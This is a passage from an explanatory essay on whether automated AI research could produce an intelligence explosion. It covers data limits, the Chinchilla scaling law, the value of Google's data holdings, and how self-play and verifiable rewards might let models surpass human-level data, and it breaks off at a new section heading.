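That figure looks well above 1, but it depends on what share of research consists of very long tasks. Tadepalli's main estimate of that share uses 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Whole research projects can last months, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with a clear scope and an automatic score. Allowing for uncertainty in all his inputs, he gives a range of 0.60 to 8.22 for the figure.

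Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, giving an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because efficiency had the lower value in 80% of simulations.

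Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiment computing counts as a research input, as in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI measure, research effort grows about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency figure drops from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli includes the 3.2-fold rate only as the upper end of his range.

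In his model, people always do some of the research, and he says full automation would need a different model. In the simple loop, where AI does all the research, the capability condition would no longer matter. The efficiency condition held in 56% of his simulations. An AI that judged much better than any person which ideas to pursue might also speed up research in a way his model barely captures, since it would count only as more efficient at that task.

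### Waiting for training to finish

Many software improvements help only after the developer has trained a new model, which can take months. The simple loop leaves out this delay by assuming that the AI can use each improvement as soon as it finds it. Ho and Whitfill point out that in the standard model, enough researchers could make unlimited progress almost immediately. In practice, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries would depend on earlier ones.

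The philosopher Toby Ord studied the effect of this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. In the simple model, progress becomes infinite in a finite time when *r* is above 1. Ord shows that, with the delay included, this can happen only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential otherwise.

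Suppose new software comes into use only once every three months, and research is otherwise as productive as in the earlier table. Ten doublings would then take 48 months instead of 38 at *r* = 1.2, and 30 instead of 20 at *r* = 2. Progress would still accelerate, because each generation of researchers would be more productive than the last.

More efficient algorithms can also shorten training, but the developer has to trade training speed against model quality. If its algorithms become four times as efficient, it could train a model with four times the effective compute in the same time, or one with twice the effective compute in half the time. Some improvements, such as ways to run an existing model with less compute, need no new training, so each round of these improvements could be much faster.

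### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Some algorithms save little computing on small models but a great deal on large ones. As developers trained larger models, they gained more from these algorithms, and the usual estimates count all of that gain as software progress. With a fixed stock of computers, this source of progress would shrink.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested how large the gain from better software has been by retraining older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the results to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli, the team's results account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold, which leaves only about 2.6-fold for everything else, or about 9% a year over the eleven years.

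If only those gains counted, dividing them by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff would give an *r* of about 0.1. Each doubling would then take 512 times as long as the last, and the feedback loop would be negligible.

But this figure is probably too low for a firm that already owns enormous computers. An algorithm that would have been useless on the small machines of 2012 can greatly reduce the computation needed on those of 2026, even if they never grow again. The firm would lose the automatic gains that come from applying known algorithms to larger models, but could still discover new algorithms suited to the computers it has. A realistic value of *r* should therefore lie between 0.1 and the usual estimates.

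Dependence on scale also strengthens the case that computing power limits research. If an idea works only in large models, researchers cannot tell from small experiments whether it is worth using. They would have to run more experiments near the size of the largest models, and a fixed stock of computers can run only a limited number.

### What would have to be measured

The most useful measurement would be how quickly leading models become more efficient to run at a given level of performance. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The four estimates of this rate that he combines range from about 9% growth a year to more than a threefold increase.

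His preferred estimate is based on the prices of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, because developers do not publish what their best models cost to run. Developers could measure those costs directly and track how they change when more people, or more AIs, work on reducing them.

Measuring how far computing limits research would take experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers different computing budgets at random and comparing how many improvements they find. If a group with a tenth of the computing found nearly as many, a fixed stock of computers would be a mild constraint. If it found close to a tenth as many, extra AI researchers would soon run out of useful work. They also propose measuring how often algorithms that work in small models still work in large ones, and how much of past software progress came from better training data.

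One commenter on their post doubted this was feasible and suggested looking instead at the tasks AI would have to take over and what stops it from doing them. Anthropic has begun to do this by sorting its model research into 378 kinds of task and rating how far AI has automated each. But it publishes only totals, so Tadepalli could not replace his indirect estimate from time horizons with this data.

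Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their proposals are limited in practice, because testing whether an algorithm helps at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

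## What has Google-scale data contributed so far?

Besides improving its software, a firm can improve an AI without more computers by training it on data the firm already owns. The argument for Google's resources assumed that AI research lacked data and computing power but not ideas. If that was right about data, the firm with the largest collection should have pulled ahead. Google was training language models on trillions of words by 2007, but it was OpenAI that built GPT-3, a model that could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples, thirteen years later and without Google's private collections.

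### What Google holds, and what it can train on

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have made public. They used Google's search index as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines cover. They estimated that the index covers about 250 billion pages, though it could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Their central estimate for the text on those pages is 510 trillion tokens, about 33 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

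Most of this text is also available to Google's rivals. Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages, holds about 130 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues think that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10% to 40% of web text without losing much performance. That would leave roughly 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens, more than the 10 trillion or so in the largest training sets of 2024. A rival could therefore train a leading model without Google's index.

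Google's other holdings are harder for rivals to copy, but also harder for Google to use.

| Holding | What an AI could learn from it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | What people want to know, and which pages satisfy them | Privacy, and most queries are only a few words long |
| Scanned books | Long, edited writing on almost every subject | Copyright |
| YouTube | Speech, movement and practical skills | The computing needed to process video, and creators' rights |
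| Gmail | How people work and talk in private | Privacy |
| Maps and street photographs | Roads, buildings and places | Little connection to most intellectual work |

The law on using books to train AI is still developing. In 2015 an American appeals court let Google scan books to make them searchable and show short extracts, but did not rule on training AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge found that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed books, so Google's head start in scanning did not stop a younger company from building its own collection.

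Google says it does not train its Gemini models on people's Gmail messages. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that any developer will use private messages at scale. Doing so would raise legal problems, and the messages are spread across competing companies' platforms.

Video is the largest of these stocks by volume. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds 1,350 trillion tokens of video, or about 1.4 million years of footage at their rate of 30 tokens per second. Only a small part of that is language, because people speak two or three words a second, so a language model trained only on transcripts would miss most of what the videos contain.

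### Trillions of words and no way to use them

In 2006 Google published counts of the word sequences in a trillion words of web text. The text was a million times the size of the Brown Corpus, an earlier collection of English. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), urged their field to stop looking for elegant theories of language and use data instead.

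Halevy and colleagues' best example was a program, written by two other researchers, that removed an unwanted object from a picture and filled the gap with a piece of another photo. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photos to draw on, but the same algorithm worked well with millions. Halevy and colleagues also pointed out that machine translation and speech recognition had advanced furthest because people translate and transcribe every day, leaving a huge record of correct answers that doesn't exist for tasks nobody does routinely.

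Google's translation software used a language model to judge which of several possible translations sounded most natural. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained such models on up to 2 trillion tokens (here, whole words and punctuation marks). Each model was essentially a table of up to 300 billion short word sequences and how often each occurred.

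To estimate how likely "mat" is after "sat on the", such a model divides the number of times "sat on the mat" appears in its text by the number of times "sat on the" appears. If the full sequence never appears, the model looks up a shorter one, such as "on the mat", and applies a penalty. Brants and colleagues used a very crude version of this rule, which they called Stupid Backoff. It took little computation to run on large collections, and its quality approached that of a much more careful method as the amount of text grew. This supported the view that enough data can make up for a lack of clever ideas.

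But a table of counts generalizes poorly from one sentence to another. Counting the words in a sentence about a cat sitting on a mat does not help it predict that a kitten will lie on a rug. Counting longer sequences doesn't solve the problem because there are too many possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10²⁵ possible five-word sequences, about five trillion times the number of words Google had. Halevy and colleagues wrote that their trillion words could be the basis of a complete model for certain tasks, "if only we knew how to ...".

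The transformer, a type of neural network that Google's researchers introduced in 2017, was a much better way of doing that. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI trained this transformer on 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Google had used in 2007. About 60% came from Common Crawl, 22% from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. OpenAI used less than half of the Common Crawl text it had filtered, although it repeated the Wikipedia text more than three times.

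GPT-3 also needed more computing power than anyone had devoted to a single AI experiment until shortly before. By the rule of thumb for training computation, it took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations (6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens). That is about twice Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, the record in 2018. For language models, Google had enough data long before it had the method or was spending enough on computing.

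Other Google products also improved when the company changed its methods. In 2012 it replaced part of the speech recognition on Android phones with a deep neural network, and MIT Technology Review reports that errors fell by up to 25% almost immediately. In 2016 it began using a neural network for translation. srconstantin reports that people rated the new translations 60% to 87% better, although an automatic score that counts matching words and phrases showed no clear improvement over earlier systems. Google may have added data at the same time, but it had been collecting translations and speech for years.

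### Do breakthroughs wait for data?

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay on human-level AI, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six advances.

| Advance | Year | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Beating the world chess champion | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
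| Translating Arabic and Chinese into English | 2005 | 17 years | Under a year |
| Winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Naming objects in photographs at near-human level | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| Playing 29 Atari games at human level | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. The essay suggests that suitable algorithms have often already been published but lack good data, and that building datasets could speed up breakthroughs roughly tenfold.

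The comparison is weaker than it looks. Researchers who think a breakthrough is possible often collect data for it, so the dataset will be recent even if a lack of data wasn't what had held them back. The list also includes only successes, so it omits large datasets that nobody knew how to use. The comparison ignores hardware, which improved enormously over the same period. GPT-3 doesn't fit the pattern, because its type of network was three years old, whereas Google had gathered 1.8 trillion tokens for translation fifteen years earlier.

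The essay's argument is stronger where people have to label the data, as they did for ImageNet before the 2012 jump in image recognition. Google later tested how much further its own images could improve image recognition.

### Three hundred million labelled pictures

Image Search gave Google far more labelled pictures for training than ImageNet contained. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues used JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million pictures in 18,291 categories. An algorithm labelled the pictures using text on the web, links between pages and feedback from users, and about 20% of the labels were wrong.

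Sun and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of this data and then adapted them to other tasks. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase improved it by about the same amount. For example, going from 30 million to 300 million pictures would help about as much as going from 3 million to 30 million, but would take ten times as many new pictures.

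The total gain was useful but modest. A network trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures named the main object correctly 77.5% of the time. Training it first on JFT-300M, which has 250 times as many pictures, raised this to 79.2%, removing about one error in thirteen. On a test of locating objects in pictures, the best score rose from 34.3 to 37.4. Larger networks benefited more. A 152-layer network gained about 3 points on that test, while a 50-layer network gained 1.87.

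These results probably understate how useful the pictures could be. Training took two months on 50 graphics chips, and Sun and colleagues stopped after four passes through the data instead of the roughly ten in a full schedule. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a review of such experiments, treats the results as a lower bound partly for this reason. It also reports that another team found the same logarithmic pattern with pictures from Instagram, so Google was not the only firm with a useful private collection.

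Google later expanded its collection to nearly 3 billion pictures. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that a model trained on the larger set was better than one of the same size trained on the smaller set, even before the smaller set's pictures began to repeat. The larger set therefore helped partly for some reason other than avoiding repeats, perhaps because its pictures were more varied or better labeled.

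### How data and model size trade off

A similar relationship holds for text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

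*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

*N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. More data can shrink only the third term.

The published numbers contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results by reading the colours of points in one of the original charts. Their own fit matched these results much better. One of the original authors then confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the numbers for publication had made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is:

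*L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658*

Multiplying the data by ten therefore divides the third term by 10^0.3658, or about 2.3. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, and to hypothetical variations on it. Training compute is shown relative to Chinchilla's.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
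|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10 | 1.931 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 1.929 |
| About 3.2 times as much of each | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 10 | 1.921 |
| Ten times the data, a tenth of the parameters | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 1 | 2.031 |

With ten times the data, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 13.9% to 14.5%. No amount of data could raise it above about 15% in a model of this size. The original, mistaken formula overstates the fall in loss from the tenfold increase by about 60%.

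The last row shows why data is of little use without computing power. Processing ten times as many tokens with the same computers means using a model a tenth of the size, and the loss goes up. A firm that already has enough text for its computers gains almost nothing from more of the same kind.

Until 2022, most developers trained language models that were too large for the amount of data they used. In 2020, researchers had advised that a tenfold increase in computing should go mainly into a model 5.5 times as large, with only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed that advice, and several of the largest models were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Google's LaMDA used 168 billion, less than a tenth of what the company's translation team had used fifteen years earlier. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, which works out to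 about 20 tokens per parameter.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its prediction about how to balance model size and training data by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had used about the same training compute. The comparison included MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning and language tasks.

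| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Predicted loss, corrected formula | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on all but four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks, even though it was a quarter of the size and therefore much cheaper to run. A small fall in loss can evidently accompany a large gain in ability. However, DeepMind had also changed the training algorithm and the mix of texts, which could explain some of the improvement. Because Chinchilla was trained on more text, it was also more likely to have seen some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this was less of a problem for MMLU and BIG-bench, so they gave those results more weight.

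Several of the exceptions were in formal reasoning. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in college mathematics and formal logic, and on BIG-bench's tests of mathematical induction and logical arguments. These are only a few tests, but they suggest that more text helps less with some skills than with others.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed various parts of the original analysis and found that its main advice stayed much the same. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the quality of the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a fixed training budget. Many developers now train smaller models on much more text than this, because smaller models cost less to run. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used about ten times as much data as the rule recommends.

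### Did data decide who leads?

OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the front of the field without a search engine's records. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a collection of books and GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit. It has published less about the data for later models, but their tokenizers offer some clues. A tokenizer splits text into word pieces, and its list of pieces depends on the text used to build it. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) works backwards from these lists to estimate that the text used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 62.6% computer code, and that 39% of the text used for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. The models themselves may have been trained on a different mix.

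Large amounts of code and foreign-language text are available outside Google. Rivals could even take data from Google's own services. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to help train GPT-4. At 150 words a minute, that is about 9 billion words, which is small compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. Google has also had to look beyond its own collections. Fortune (2024) described both OpenAI and Google as racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it.

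Although Google has the most AI chips and probably the largest collection of data, it has not used them to build a lasting lead. It remains one of the leading developers but is not clearly ahead. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the top two places on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, and on 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model, with restricted access at first.

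This record counts against the idea that a developer needs data on Google's scale to compete. Public text was enough for OpenAI to get started, and success then brought in money for data and computers. Google's private data may still be useful for AI. Google might have fallen further behind without them, or might have used them badly, as Goertzel's doubts about its culture would suggest.

Google's records give it an advantage in search, where a company learns from which results people click. In *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that the firm illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered Google to give qualified competitors some data from its search index and some data on how people interact with search results. He did not make it share its advertising data or sell its Chrome browser. He also banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's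 search engine or its Gemini app, to keep its dominance in search from spreading to generative AI. Google has appealed.

The ruling would help rivals find web pages more than it would help them train models. The index data are mainly page addresses and facts about the pages, such as when Google last visited them, so rivals would still have to collect the text themselves. An AI company could use the data to build a better search engine for its chatbot, which would make the chatbot's answers more current. This could weaken one of Google's advantages without making anyone's underlying model more capable.

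### How long will human text last?

All developers draw on much the same stock of public writing, and their training sets have been growing quickly. To estimate the size of that stock, Villalobos and colleagues start with the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, remove the low-quality text and then allow for training on the rest more than once. Training on the same text again works almost as well as training on new text for the first few passes, so they treat repetition as a limited increase in the stock. For example, if a fifth of the text is good enough and repetition triples its value, the result is about 300 trillion tokens, which is also their central estimate. Their range is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

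The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the full stock of 300 trillion in about four years. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% chance that developers will fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. If developers trained smaller models on five times as much data as the 20-token rule recommends, the stock would last only until 2027.

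In 2022 the same group wrongly predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality because it assumed that books, papers and other curated writing would make up around half of the total. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, and that models could learn from the same text several times. Better methods thus enlarged the stock of usable text, and they could do so again.

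Using up the stock would not stop progress immediately. Developers could keep making models larger while using the same data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be equivalent to as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute before the gains level off. By the corrected formula, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would also have little left to gain from more text of the same kind, because its data term would be only about 0.011, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. This figure is only a rough guide, since 300 trillion tokens is far beyond the 500 billion on which Hoffmann and colleagues tested the formula.

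Developers have started to rely on other sources of data. They buy writing from publishers and websites, pay experts to produce examples and, as Denain and Wu found, use their own models to generate training material. Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on data to overtake spending on chips if data became the bottleneck. OpenAI alone has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, so the market for data would have to be enormous for that to happen.

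In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought that AI-generated data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the answers. AI has since advanced very quickly in mathematics. To train models on generated data in these fields, a firm needs good problems, reliable ways to check the answers and a lot of inference compute. Having a search engine's archive doesn't automatically give it any of these.

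## Can human-made data take AI beyond human level?

A language model learns by predicting what people have written, so it scores best when it matches them, including their mistakes. If most students would get a physics problem wrong, the most accurate prediction of a student's answer is a wrong one. More text makes the predictions more accurate, but the model should still end up about as good as the people who wrote the text. If this imitation argument is right, existing data don't contain what an AI needs to become superhuman, and even a firm that owned every text in the world could use them only to reach human level.

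Developers have found several ways past this limit. Some get more out of human data, and others do without it.

### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the imitation argument with chess. They trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on written records of games from the website Lichess. Each model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The researchers gave the models neither the rules nor the players' ratings, so the models had to learn chess by predicting the next character in a record.

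Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of around 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the model with a limit of 1,500 did not exceed that limit.

The improvement came from how the models chose their moves. A language model gives every possible move a probability and then picks one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly it favors the more probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would, while close to 0 it always plays the most probable move. Suppose 40% of players would find the best move in some position and 10% would make each of six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model finds the best move 40% of the time. Near 0 it finds it every time, because more players would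 choose the best move than any single mistake.

The two successful models beat their teachers only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 performs as well as the average of its teachers, so it can't beat the best of them. In games played by the 1,000-limit model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move. Much of that increase came from large gains in a few positions where a weak player would probably have blundered.

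A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that moves varied less in the games with a limit of 1,500 than in the others, and they think this is why the third model failed. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models and from positions common enough to compare, which leaves out most of the middle game. A vote also can't choose a move that nobody plays. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond human experts.

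### Knowing what no single person knows

A model can also learn from people who are good at different things. For example, three specialists might each always answer correctly in their own field and guess among four answers in the other two. Each would get half of all questions right. A model that imitates all three would give the correct answer a probability of 50% in every field, and each wrong answer about 17%. At a low temperature, it would pick the most probable answer and so get everything right.

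Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their closest experiment, a simulation, five artificial experts each used a differently distorted version of the correct rule to sort points into ten classes. A model trained on 10,000 examples, each labelled by a randomly chosen expert, beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

Large language models already know more subjects than any person. Whether that makes them superhuman depends on the definition. Breadth helps a system outperform every individual, but Genewein and colleagues base their threshold for superintelligence on tens of thousands of cooperating experts, who together have the same knowledge. A single system might still connect findings from fields whose specialists never talk to each other. The proof doesn't cover that case, because it assumes the questions resemble ones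 the experts have already answered.

### Learning from games instead of people

DeepMind's first AlphaGo started with human knowledge. One of its neural networks learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through games against itself. AlphaGo Zero did without that knowledge, starting from random moves and given only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that describes it, warns that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on what a system can achieve.

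AlphaGo Zero improves by repeating a loop:

1. In each position, the network suggests promising moves, and the program explores 1,600 continuations.
2. This search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays the game out against itself, and the rules decide who won.
4. Training adjusts the network to choose the better moves directly and to predict the winner.
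5. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

Search raised the finished AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055, for its network alone, to 5,185.

| Program | Human games? | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Several months | Beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 4.9 million games in 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | AlphaGo Zero's algorithm, with human games and hand-made features | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
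| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | No | 29 million games in 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human openings in the corners of the board and later chose new ones over them. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn "ladders", a simple pattern of repeated captures, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

The 100–0 result understates the value of human games as training data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues tested two changes to its design separately, each added around 600 Elo points. A fairer test trained the same network design only to predict human moves. This version was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Imitation alone was therefore not enough, but a system could start from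 human games and still surpass humans, as AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master did when they beat the best players.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied a similar method to chess, shogi and Go without adding game-specific knowledge. AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

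Self-play replaces human data with computing. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move during training. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing its 4.9 million training games one after another would take about 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind had to run some 1,500 games at once. A firm using self-play needs many computers, an exact simulation of the task and a reliable way to tell who won.

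### Rewards for answers a computer can check

A computer can often judge work in mathematics and programming, even though neither has an opponent to play against. It can compare an answer with the correct one, run a program against tests or check a formal proof. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem, often eight, and learns from the computer's scores. People have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but not worked solutions, so the model could in principle find methods nobody has written down.

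Models improved greatly in both fields after developers adopted this training, most visibly in the Olympiad and FrontierMath results of 2025 and 2026. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, it will be an answer that no human text contained. But companies don't publish how much of this progress comes from verifiable rewards rather than from larger models or better pretraining.

Researchers have studied smaller, openly available models to find out whether this training adds new abilities or only makes models better at using those they already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models solved a problem on the first try, and at least once in many tries, before and after this training. The trained models did better on the first try, but the original models solved more problems when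 both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of science and mathematics problems, with 128 tries per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before this training than after it.

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves each of two hard problems in 1% of its tries, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each one within 256 tries. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 50% but lowers it on the other to 0.01%, its average first-try score rises from 1% to about 25%, while its average score over 256 tries falls from 92% to 51%.

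Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They checked by hand whether the original models were just guessing, and found correct reasoning in at least one solution to 24 of the 25 hardest school-arithmetic problems that the original model solved. They also found that a model could gain new ability by learning from a stronger model's solutions. This helps a developer trying to catch up, but the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from.

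Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same trade-off in a 14-billion-parameter model. Its first-try score rose by 2.1 points, while the share of problems it solved within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through training on school arithmetic. Its first-try score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. A planted arithmetic error was about as easy to detect from the model's internal activity at the end of training as at the start. Bangera and Gupta take this as a sign that training did not change how the model reasons. However, they tested only one kind of internal signal, and the rise over 256 tries was about three problems out of 128.

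Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a different explanation for why scores over many tries fall. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem can't raise the 256-try score. But it can make the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. In one experiment, a model trained on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, its first-try score on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its 256-try score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

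Chen and colleagues also found that early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 tries, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight tries, it scored higher than the original model on difficult tests that allowed 256 tries per problem.

This is good evidence that the usual training method causes some of the decline. It is weaker evidence of entirely new ability, because a model that solves a problem in 0.2% of its tries will still fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides, cites a proof that a broad family of these methods can make no progress if the original model never produces a correct answer. That condition is much stricter than failing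 a few hundred times.

The difference between new ability and greater reliability also shrinks as tasks get longer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Training that only made the model more reliable at steps it already knew would therefore let it solve problems it had almost never solved before. But if one step required an idea the model never came up with, greater reliability on the other 49 would not help.

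These studies provide little evidence about the largest models because they used models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and far less training than leading developers can afford. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or tasks in which a model acts and receives the results, might produce new abilities.

### The human-quality ceiling

Verifiable rewards let AI learn from something other than human answers, but people still write many of the exercises. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson considers what happens when AI outgrows those exercises. His "human-quality ceiling" is the best training data that developers could easily get from human experts or from things people have made. For example, a good undergraduate's worked solution is below the ceiling, and a superintelligence's would be above it.

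While AI is below human level, developers can improve its training data by drawing on good work and expertise that already exist. They filter out bad web pages and pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models for AI training. Developers can also have an AI try to recreate a complicated piece of software.

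Once an AI matches the best human demonstrations, it has nothing better to copy. It could produce a better demonstration by thinking for a long time, and developers could then train the next model to do as well without the long thinking. AlphaGo Zero does this with its search, but outside games it can be hard to tell whether longer thinking has produced a better answer. The long thinking also uses computing power that the developers could have used for experiments.

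Davidson does not think progress would stop at human level, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Experts already write exercises that they couldn't solve, and an AI that solves them produces data above human level.

He also expects human data to become less useful as AI research moves on. Today's models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them. If an AI invents a method to replace one of these, other models will have only its account to learn from, and current models learn poorly from a few examples. The AI could write thousands of explanations and exercises for its successors, but this would take time and computing power. One reader commented that AI may need to learn as efficiently as people before progress can accelerate at all, since good judgement about research has to keep up with a changing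 field.

### Would the ceiling stop progress from accelerating?

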